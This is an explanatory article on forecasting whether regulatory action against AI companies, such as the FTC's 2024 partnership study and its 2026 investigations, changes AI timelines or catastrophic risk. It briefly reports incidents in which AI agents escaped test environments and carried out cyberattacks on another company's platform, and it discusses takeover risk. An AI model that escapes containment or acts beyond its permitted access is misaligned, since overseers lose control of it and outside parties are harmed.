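# Forecasting whether regulatory action against AI companies changes AI timelines and catastrophic risk

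## What an inquiry is and what forecasters ask about it

Regulatory action against an AI company is any official step aimed at it, from a request for information to a court-ordered break-up. Most such steps concern familiar matters such as mergers, misleading advertising and the handling of personal data. Some forecasters also ask whether a given action will change how soon very capable AI arrives or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. This question is hard to answer because many events separate the action from either outcome, and because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

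One attempt to quantify this concerns an inquiry that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, announced on 25 January 2024. The FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Fortune (2024) put the investments at more than $19 billion. Such deals tie AI developers to the companies that own the data centres. For example, O'Brien (2024) reported in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft's OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power and in return got exclusive rights to much of what OpenAI built. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, wanted to know whether such ties gave dominant firms undue influence or privileged access. British and EU authorities were already looking at the Microsoft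 deal.

The companies had 45 days to reply under oath. In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2024), the FTC asked for the agreements and the reasons behind them, for evidence of each partner's influence over the other's products, prices and staffing, for senior managers' documents on exclusivity and competition, and for anything the companies had already given to other governments. It did not ask about safety testing or how fast anyone planned to build more capable models, so any effect on those would have to be indirect.

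Eli Lifland, who ranked first in the forecasting initiative of the research organisation RAND according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, asked about that indirect effect on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The price of a "yes" there serves as the traders' joint estimate of the event's probability. Lifland's market, *Will the FTC inquiry into Microsoft/OpenAI and Amazon/Google/Anthropic relationships*, resolves yes if he judges that the inquiry set off events that led to a change with "non-negligible impact on ai timelines or level of catastrophic risk", and no otherwise. He wrote that he meant to leave the rule fairly vague, might consult others, would not bet, and might settle the question early if the answer became obvious.

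On 5 January 2025 the price was 11%. The market appears to have had a closing date in 2027 and about 15 traders, so the price reflected the opinions of a few interested people. Later that month the FTC's staff published a report on the partnerships, according to an update to BABL AI's *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024).

### From study to appeal

"Inquiry" can mean several stages of very different legal force. In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) sets out the whole sequence.

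The least severe kind of inquiry is the study. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to demand written answers from a company without suspecting it of wrongdoing, and a company that ignores the order faces a penalty for each day of default after a 30-day grace period. The January 2024 orders were of this kind, as were the orders about chatbots and children that the FTC sent to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, in September 2025. A study can force a company to disclose information but not to change anything, although the agency may use what it learns to start a case later.

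In an investigation, by contrast, officials are looking for a violation. Their main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, a formal order, similar to a subpoena, for documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened an investigation that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and others over risks to consumers. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The demands covered marketing and privacy policies, but also security incidents and safeguards, which are much closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the 2024 orders. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify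 in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

Investigations are normally secret, so forecasters know only about those that an agency or its target discloses or that someone leaks, and these may not be typical.

The FTC can follow an inquiry with a complaint only if it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. The company may settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order without admitting liability and gives up its right to appeal. The public then has 30 days to comment before the agency decides whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge holds a trial and recommends an order or a dismissal. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, the company can take an adverse decision to a federal court of appeals,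 and the loser there can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Other enforcers can also take action. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

The remedy is what the company must do once it has lost or settled. Most FTC orders bind a company 60 days after it receives them, unless the Commission or a court suspends them, but an order to sell off assets binds only after all appeals have ended. A break-up would therefore be the slowest remedy to take effect, although it would change an AI company the most. A forecaster who expects very capable AI within a year or two has little reason to expect a break-up to delay it directly, but the threat of one might change a company's behaviour earlier.

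The agency can act faster in two ways. It can ask a federal court for an injunction before finishing its own case, which it has done mostly to hold up mergers. When notified of a large merger, it can also issue a "second request" for information, the only kind of information request that itself delays what a company plans to do. The companies then can't close the deal until a set period after they comply.

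The orders an authority can issue depend on the law it enforces. The entries below on antitrust and consumer protection follow the FTC's memo. The example for data protection is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the example for export control is the US licensing system.

| Body of law | Usual concern | What an authority or court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Mergers and conduct that harm competition | End the conduct, abandon a merger, sell assets; in some US cases, criminal penalties and triple damages |
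| Consumer protection | Deception, and unfair injury to consumers | End the practice, compensate consumers; civil penalties, mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |
| Data protection | Collection and use of personal data | Limit or stop the use of the data, erase it, pay a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| Export control | Sensitive technology going abroad | Apply for a licence before exporting, which the government may refuse or grant with conditions |

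Antitrust law affects who owns and controls AI companies, and consumer protection law affects what they may sell and claim. Data protection law can apply to developers' training data, and regulators can also use it to take a service off the market in one country. Export control differs from the other three because a government can use it without first showing wrongdoing, and because it directly affects the supply of advanced chips. None of the four includes a general power to limit how capable a model a company may train, so an enforcer who wanted such a limit would have to seek it through a case about some other violation.

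### Timelines, risk and counterfactual effect

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a particular level of capability, and they mean little unless the forecaster names that level. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They all now expect it in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Because of that assumption, their forecast can serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of an intervention.

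The baseline is unsteady, though. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 likely, mainly because of new estimates of how fast work at Anthropic was speeding up. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by at least about a year in three months, for reasons unrelated to any regulator. If an inquiry moved the true date by a few weeks, nobody could detect the change among revisions that large.

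The best-known yardstick of progress is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an AI model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

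1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half. A model with a horizon of ten hours, then, completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. It does not follow that the model can work unsupervised for ten hours on anything at all.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This rate gives a rough way to convert a delay into lost capability. If an action delayed a developer by one month, its best model on any given date would have a horizon about 18% shorter than otherwise. A delay of 3.6 months would halve the horizon.

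Such a gap could be hard to detect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Such an error would shift all the horizons together, so comparisons between models would still hold, but we would not know to within a month when AI crosses a particular threshold. Lifland and his co-authors add that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they have begun to rely on other measures, such as how much AI speeds up software engineers.

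Catastrophic risk has no comparable measure. It is the probability that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. No such event has happened, so estimates rest on argument and judgement rather than observed frequency. Risk and timelines can also change independently. A company might tighten its security after an investigation without delaying any releases, or litigation might delay its releases by three months without any of that time going to safety work.

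The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For risk, one can write

effect = (risk if the regulator acts) − (risk if the same regulator, in the same circumstances, does not).

Regulators often act after something has gone wrong. According to CBS News, the FTC's 2026 investigation came amid reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. A year with an investigation may well be more dangerous than a year without one even if the investigation helps, so comparing such years would give the wrong answer about the investigation's effect.

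Lifland's rule is looser than this definition. It requires the inquiry to have started the events, but not that the change would have been unlikely without it. Suppose Microsoft had reduced its control over OpenAI after the FTC's study, but the British or European authorities would have brought about the same change a month later. The inquiry would have started the events but made almost no difference to the outcome. A trader who thinks counterfactually would then expect the question to resolve no, though someone who reads the rule literally could defend a yes.

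### What the 11% refers to

The price is a forecast of what Lifland will come to believe. The market resolves no unless he is persuaded, so a real effect that is too small to trace probably counts as no effect, which lowers the price. The vague threshold could raise or lower it, because people may disagree about whether a week's delay is negligible. The word "or" raises it, because a change in either timelines or risk is enough.

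Direction plays no part in the rule. An inquiry that made a catastrophe less likely would resolve the market yes, and so would one that made it more likely, or that sped AI up. The probability of yes is therefore a sum:

P(yes) = P(risk falls) + P(risk rises) + P(timelines shift but risk hardly changes),

counting only changes large enough to pass the threshold. Two traders can agree on 11% and disagree completely about whether the FTC did well to open the inquiry, one of them putting nearly all of the probability on the first term and the other on the second.

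A trader who thinks the inquiry is more likely to lower catastrophic risk than to raise it may still not favour it, because the sizes of the effects matter too. Suppose the inquiry has a 9% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 2% chance of raising it by 1 point, which add up to the same 11%. The expected reduction is 0.009 points and the expected increase is 0.02 points, so the inquiry slightly raises the expected risk, even though it is more than four times as likely to lower the risk as to raise it.

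## Four views of what regulatory action does to AI risk

Some people expect regulatory action to make an AI catastrophe less likely, some expect it to make one more likely, and others expect little difference. Their arguments amount to four views. A forecaster can hold more than one, because each fits some kinds of action better than others. For example, a forecaster might think that FTC studies achieve nothing but that a legal limit on computing power would matter a great deal.

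### Most actions change nothing that matters

This view starts from the premise that AI develops faster than governments can regulate it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to disclose more about safety, until September 2025. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Shakeel Hashim asks why anyone should expect binding rules in less than a year when a fairly light transparency law took almost three. At the pace METR now reports, AI time horizons would double more than nine times in those 34 months, so the models on sale when officials finished would be very different from the ones they began by studying.

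Another weakness of enforcement is that it usually starts only after a company has acted. In *Too little, too late*, Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argue that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement can't keep up with technology markets. A law review article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise concludes that rules made in advance are likely to work better on AI than antitrust cases.

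Some cases would also fail. Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Oregon, doubted that a case against Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI would succeed in court. In ICLE's *Dirk Auer on the DOJ/FTC AI Antitrust Investigation*, he said that the market for generative AI looked very competitive and that start-ups gained a great deal from their deals with large technology companies.

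Politics can also stop an inquiry. In October 2026 Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, advised people to take reports of the agency's new AI investigation "with a huge grain of salt". Her reason was that the current chair had said only President Trump decides what the agency does (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Days earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which he called "morally" binding.

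Finally, companies adapt to regulatory action. If a court made a developer give up an exclusive contract for computing power, the developer might sign a non-exclusive contract for the same chips and keep training as before.

The 11% price on Lifland's market fits this view.

But the argument is about typical actions, and the expected effect may depend on the exceptions. If 19 actions in 20 do nothing and the twentieth halts training at the leading company, the average effect is far from zero. Several of the people who supply the evidence also draw different conclusions from it. Hashim thinks slow lawmaking is a reason to push for stronger rules now. Auer expects more regulation to delay investment deals and so slow research, which would affect timelines.

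### Binding limits buy time, and time lowers risk

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and recommends policy. The group wants a kind of limit that none of the four bodies of law described above provides. It worries most about the period when AI takes over AI research, because progress could then become so fast that developers would have only months to find out whether each new system was safe. A slower pace would let researchers do more safety work at each level of capability and give governments longer to react. The group thinks extra time would be most useful late in this period, when the danger is greatest and researchers have more capable AI to help them.

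In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four ways to pace development within one country.

| Option | What companies would have to do | A weakness that the group admits |
|---|---|---|
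| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to run existing models for customers | Companies could stockpile training data beforehand |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Use, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Most of the extra time comes at low levels of capability, where it is worth less |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least about nine months earlier | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
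| Cap on risk | Stay below a set level, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors' estimates are subjective, and companies or a hostile government could put pressure on them |

Requiring companies to publish the research makes the minimum share for safety enforceable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because much work does both. But if a company had to publish everything it did with that 25%, it would have little reason to spend it on capabilities, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

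The group illustrates the cap on risk with some example numbers. Suppose that AI at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance that it irreversibly took over. Suppose also that a cap could bring this down to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month. If each company ran that risk independently for 18 months, the total would be

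1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%,

which is close to the target. But a cap that worked would also slow the companies down. If the same transition took 30 months and the monthly risk stayed at 1%, the total would be

1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 60%.

Extra time therefore lowers total risk only if the risk per month falls enough to more than offset the additional months. The group believes it would, because companies would spend the time on safer designs and better monitoring.

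Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this case. On 30 November 2026 he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the waiting period but thought it too short. He estimated that if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei also committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland thought would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed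 in place throughout. A restriction's stated length seems to be a poor guide to the delay it causes, since a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued.

Their larger disagreement is about how much time is needed. Lifland read Amodei as implying that the US could make the risk very small with little help from other countries. Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slower development, far more than the US lead over China allows. In August, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start at once. By December, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

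The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objected that the ban would cover systems already in use. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Democrats had just won control of that Congress, but Trump could veto such a bill.

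Others are asking a court to order a halt under existing law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. No official brought the suit, so it is not regulatory action, but a court order would bind the companies just as firmly.

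The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later.

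After these admissions, the companies cannot easily call the danger imaginary. But the judge would have to halt much of an industry largely because of harm that has not happened yet, and the order would not bind developers outside the suit, including those in China.

#### The objection about China

Competition with China is also the main objection to any national slowdown. Critics argue that if American companies stop and Chinese companies continue, an authoritarian state will have the most powerful AI, and Americans will have given up their influence over how safely anyone builds it. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. Swenson reports that Trump favours rapid development to keep the US ahead.

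The AI Futures Project replies that the US has time to spare. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American companies also can't yet protect their models from a determined state. If the companies raced ahead, China might steal the results almost immediately, so a slowdown that gave the companies time to improve security might even lengthen the lead.

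Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation, says nobody has explained how a race would end well. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, he warns that the US might hand control to AI it could not trust, or provoke China into escalating the conflict. He thinks an early agreement with China would be much safer.

The reply is reasonable, but by the group's own figures a national slowdown gains at most about a year, and the estimate of China's dependence on American research is untested. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. However, computing power that companies could not use for research would pile up while the agreement lasted, and if the agreement then collapsed, progress could be extremely fast.

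### Some enforcement raises risk

Antitrust enforcers try to keep companies competing. If competition leads AI companies to neglect safety, an enforcer could succeed by the standards of antitrust law and still make a catastrophe more likely.

If a court ordered a leading developer to license its best model to competitors, more companies would be close to the frontier, and each would have less time to test a model before another company released a similar one. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described the underlying problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They wrote that all the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes "it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in *Lawfare*). A company may also think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should stay in the race for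 everyone's sake.

Regulatory action can also weaken the more careful company. Someone who thought Anthropic safer than its competitors might have worried about the FTC's 2024 study, because Anthropic depended on investment from Amazon and Google. Companies may also report less about their agents' misbehaviour if they learn that candour attracts investigators.

Governments can also single out a company deliberately. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use a system based on judgements of risk to punish a company they disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company.

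The best-documented version of this view concerns cooperation between companies. A Lawfare contributor argued in March 2026 that cautious companies may avoid working together on safety just because antitrust enforcers might object, and called this effect "dangerous". ICLE made the same point about research in general in comments to regulators, arguing that most of the harm comes from projects that companies "narrow, delay, or abandon" rather than from those that enforcers later challenge. This also matters to advocates of a slowdown, since the AI Futures Project thinks agreements between companies might be enough to carry out some of its proposals.

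A forecaster would find such harm very hard to detect. A joint safety test that never took place leaves no order, complaint or press release, so a market like Lifland's would probably not reflect it. This also makes the harm easy to exaggerate. Many companies have begun to share information about risk with METR, so fear of antitrust law has not prevented every kind of safety cooperation. However, telling an outside evaluator about a problem is legally much simpler than agreeing with a competitor to slow down.

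It is also hard to know which company is the most careful. If every developer believes it is the safest, their own claims are weak evidence, and an enforcer who tried to spare the safest company might easily protect the wrong one.

### Competition enforcement lowers risk

People who hold this view think it is dangerous in itself for a few companies to have great power. Many draw on the history of social media and search. AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* describes enforcers' frustration and guilt at having done too little, too late about the growth of the largest technology companies. Khan thinks it would be "an enormous mistake" to let AI companies police themselves as social media companies did, and she wants Congress to regulate AI as it has regulated railways, medicines and nuclear power.

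Jonathan Kanter made a similar case while he ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. National Law Journal's *AI's Threat to Innovation, Ideas Requires Strong Antitrust Oversight, Says DOJ's Kanter* (2024) quotes him saying that effective enforcement "often coincides with major industrial and technological change". On this view, the best time to enforce antitrust law is while the industry is still taking shape.

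Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a Trump administration official at the National Economic Council, saw no concentration problem for now. He counted at least five frontier developers and called it "a blessing" that they overtook one another every week. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute and once advised the FTC, had already said she expected success to depend less on having the best model than on having the best infrastructure and access to consumers. Even five companies with competing models can depend on very few suppliers of computing power.

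High prices and lost privacy are harmful effects of market power, but they are not catastrophes like mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report on AI agents, partly connects market power to catastrophe by warning that a few companies could gain political power as well. Such companies might be able to block laws that would restrain them.

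Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, connects competition to dangerous products more directly. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the threat of lawsuits makes investors unwilling to finance products that could cause great harm, and that companies, knowing this, don't build them. She credits liability with making cars safer and forcing drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She fears that if the large AI companies could collude, they would form a cartel "immune to the usual pressures of liability". She also wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, so that companies can't escape the law by winning over the federal government.

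However, liability may deter catastrophes less well than it deters faulty cars. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. The complaint in the San Francisco suit quotes Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Teachout would expect such a warning to frighten investors away, but Anthropic continues to develop frontier models.

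Holders of this view also suspect that talk of safety protects the companies already in the lead. In 2026 AI companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and suggests another way to organise talks on safety. The Trump administration, which otherwise has little in common with these critics, dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A company can both fear a catastrophe and want to keep out competitors, so evidence of self-interest does not settle whether a joint slowdown would reduce risk.

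### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much the benefits of faster AI are worth, but much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

If inquiries rarely end in binding orders soon enough to matter, Baer and Wheeler's pessimism is justified, and remedies are neither as useful as Khan hopes nor as harmful as others fear. The chilling effect on cooperation would remain, because the possibility of an order is enough to cause it.

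Even a quick order may not affect the inputs that drive progress, such as chips, data and researchers' time. A company can change its advertising or privacy policy without slowing the training of its next model. The AI Futures Project focuses its proposals on computing power and the use of AI in research because it thinks these determine how fast AI advances.

A third question is whether more competition raises risk. The weekly overtaking that Baasch called a blessing worries people who fear a race. Economists and AI researchers have built models of such races, and the answer may depend on how many companies are already competing and how far apart they are.

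It also matters whether antitrust law prevents a joint slowdown. If it does, enforcers may be blocking one of the quicker ways to reduce risk. If it doesn't, an exemption would give the companies legal protection that they don't need for safety and might abuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the opinions of a panel of antitrust experts on this question. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from antitrust agencies would be useful.

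## Breaking the question into steps and estimating each

Few people have any intuition for how likely an FTC study is to change the course of AI. They may find it easier to judge how likely the agency is to sue, or a court is to rule within three years. A forecaster can split the question into a causal chain, a sequence of steps that must all happen for the study to have a given effect, and estimate the probability of each step separately.

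For the 2024 inquiry, the most obvious chain runs through the courts:

1. The study leads to a case against at least one of the five companies.
2. The case ends in a binding order before the AI capability in question arrives.
3. The order affects computing power, money, staff or safety practice.
4. Competitors and workarounds do not cancel the effect.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the steps, provided that the forecaster estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If the vertical bar means "given", then

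The probability of the whole chain is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the step before it: that there is a case, that it leads to an order in time, that the order affects an input, and that the effect survives.

For a case to count, the study must have led to it. In January 2025 the FTC staff wrote that the study was too narrow for a comprehensive legal analysis of the partnerships. A case could also begin for other reasons. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened an investigation of Microsoft after more than a year of informal interviews with its competitors and business partners. Those interviews began at least two months before the study, so the study can't have prompted them, though its findings may have helped the investigation. In February 2026 the FTC was still demanding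 evidence from Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

The chance of an order in time depends on AI timelines as well as on the courts. A forecaster might think an order has a 5% chance of coming in time if the capability arrives by the end of 2027, and a 55% chance if it arrives later. If she considers the two dates equally likely, the overall chance is 30%. If she becomes 90% confident of the early date, and nothing about the FTC or the courts has changed, the overall chance falls to 10%.

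An order's effect on the inputs to AI depends on what it covers. FTC staff found that the partnerships included discounted computing power, commitments to spend billions of dollars on cloud services, and limits on developers' dealings with other cloud companies. One company told the agency that few developers could scale past the best existing models, and that these partnerships were an important way to stay ahead. An order that dissolved a partnership could therefore affect training directly, though one about which business secrets the partners may share probably would not.

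A developer that lost its partner could rent computing power elsewhere, but the staff also said that moving between cloud services or between types of AI chip could take a long time. So a workaround might take some months to cancel the effect.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A real estimate would start from base rates for past inquiries.

Even without litigation, the companies might change their contracts or safety practices to avoid a lawsuit, or Congress might pass a law in response to the findings.

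| Path | Assumed probability of each step | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Case 0.25; order in time 0.30; affects an input 0.40; effect survives 0.50 | 1.5% |
| Voluntary change | Companies change something because of the inquiry 0.40; the change matters 0.10 | 4% |
| New legislation | Findings lead to a law 0.05; the law matters 0.50 | 2.5% |

The inquiry has an effect if at least one path succeeds. To combine the paths, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each one fails and subtracts the result from 1:

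1 − (1 − 0.015) × (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.025) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

This formula assumes that the paths are independent. The result is slightly below the simple sum of 8% because the sum double-counts futures in which two paths succeed.

The total is fairly close to the 11% on Lifland's market, but the agreement is only weak support for the estimate. Raising the chance that a voluntary change matters from 10% to 18% would bring the total to 11%, and nobody has enough evidence to choose between those two guesses.

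The litigation path is especially sensitive because it contains four guesses. Doubling all of them gives

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 24%,

which is 16 times the original figure and raises the total to about 29%. Halving all four reduces the path to about 0.1%, but the total only falls to 6.5%, since the other two paths remain. If the litigation guesses are badly wrong, then, the total is much more likely to be far too low than far too high.

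Smaller errors also compound when estimates are multiplied. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The product of four such estimates would be more than twice the true value. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the main danger is a belief that biases every estimate the same way, such as a general conviction that regulators are weak.

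### Size and direction

A probability gives no idea of how large an effect would be. If successful litigation delayed very capable AI by six months, a 1.5% chance of it would amount to an expected delay of

0.015 × 183 days ≈ 2.7 days,

or about three days. This is an average. In 98.5% of possible futures the litigation does nothing, and in the rest it costs half a year.

Accounting for the length of each delay can reverse the ranking of the paths. Suppose a voluntary change that mattered would cause a two-week delay and a new law would cause a one-year delay. The expected delays are then about 0.6 days and 9 days. Voluntary change is the most likely path but contributes the least, while legislation accounts for nearly three quarters of the 12-day total. A forecaster with limited time for research should probably spend it on Congress.

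Some orders would speed AI up, but the estimates above treat every effect as a delay. The FTC staff worried that a cloud company might restrict the computing power available to AI developers, including its own partners. An order that prevented this could let more developers train large models sooner. If the orders that change the timeline were as likely to bring AI forward by six months as to delay it by six months, the litigation path would still have a 1.5% chance of changing the timeline, but the expected delay would be zero.

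Forecasters can catch this error by splitting each path into a part that delays AI and a part that speeds it up, then estimating the probability and size of each. They can then do the same separately for catastrophic risk.

### Steps that depend on each other

The most common mistake in multiplying the probabilities of steps is to estimate each one as if the steps were independent. To see how much this can matter, suppose there is a 25% chance that the FTC's leaders are determined to act against AI partnerships and a 75% chance that they are cautious.

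| | Brings a case | Wins an order in time, if it brings a case |
|---|---|---|
| Determined leaders | 70% | 50% |
| Cautious leaders | 10% | 10% |

Averaged over both kinds of leader, the chance of a case is 25% and the chance of winning is 20%. Multiplying these averages gives 5%. The correct answer is

0.25 × 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 9.5%,

almost twice as much. The averages mislead because a case is itself evidence about the leaders. Once the FTC has sued, the chance that they are determined rises from 25% to 70%, and the chance of an order in time rises from 20% to 38%. The forecaster should have used 38% as the second step.

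Dependence between paths matters less here. The paths may tend to succeed or fail together, since a damning report could make a lawsuit, a voluntary change and a new law all more likely. But the combined probability must still be between 4%, the probability of the most likely path, and 8%, the sum of all three. Assuming independence therefore makes the total at most about twice as high as it should be, or only slightly too low.

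### The multiple stage fallacy

People who distrust the whole method usually cite Donald Trump's first campaign. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

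Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. It objects to the 50% Silver gave for the late stages, because a candidate who had already won early primaries would be much stronger than the one he had in mind when he wrote.

The article gives several reasons why multiplying the probabilities of stages tends to produce numbers that are too small, and quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the method "a doomed methodology". Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to raise their estimates for later stages enough when they are only imagining that the earlier ones succeeded. They may also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, which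 was Silver's sixth stage. People are also reluctant to give probabilities like 95%, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely, and a sceptic has a motive to lengthen the list.

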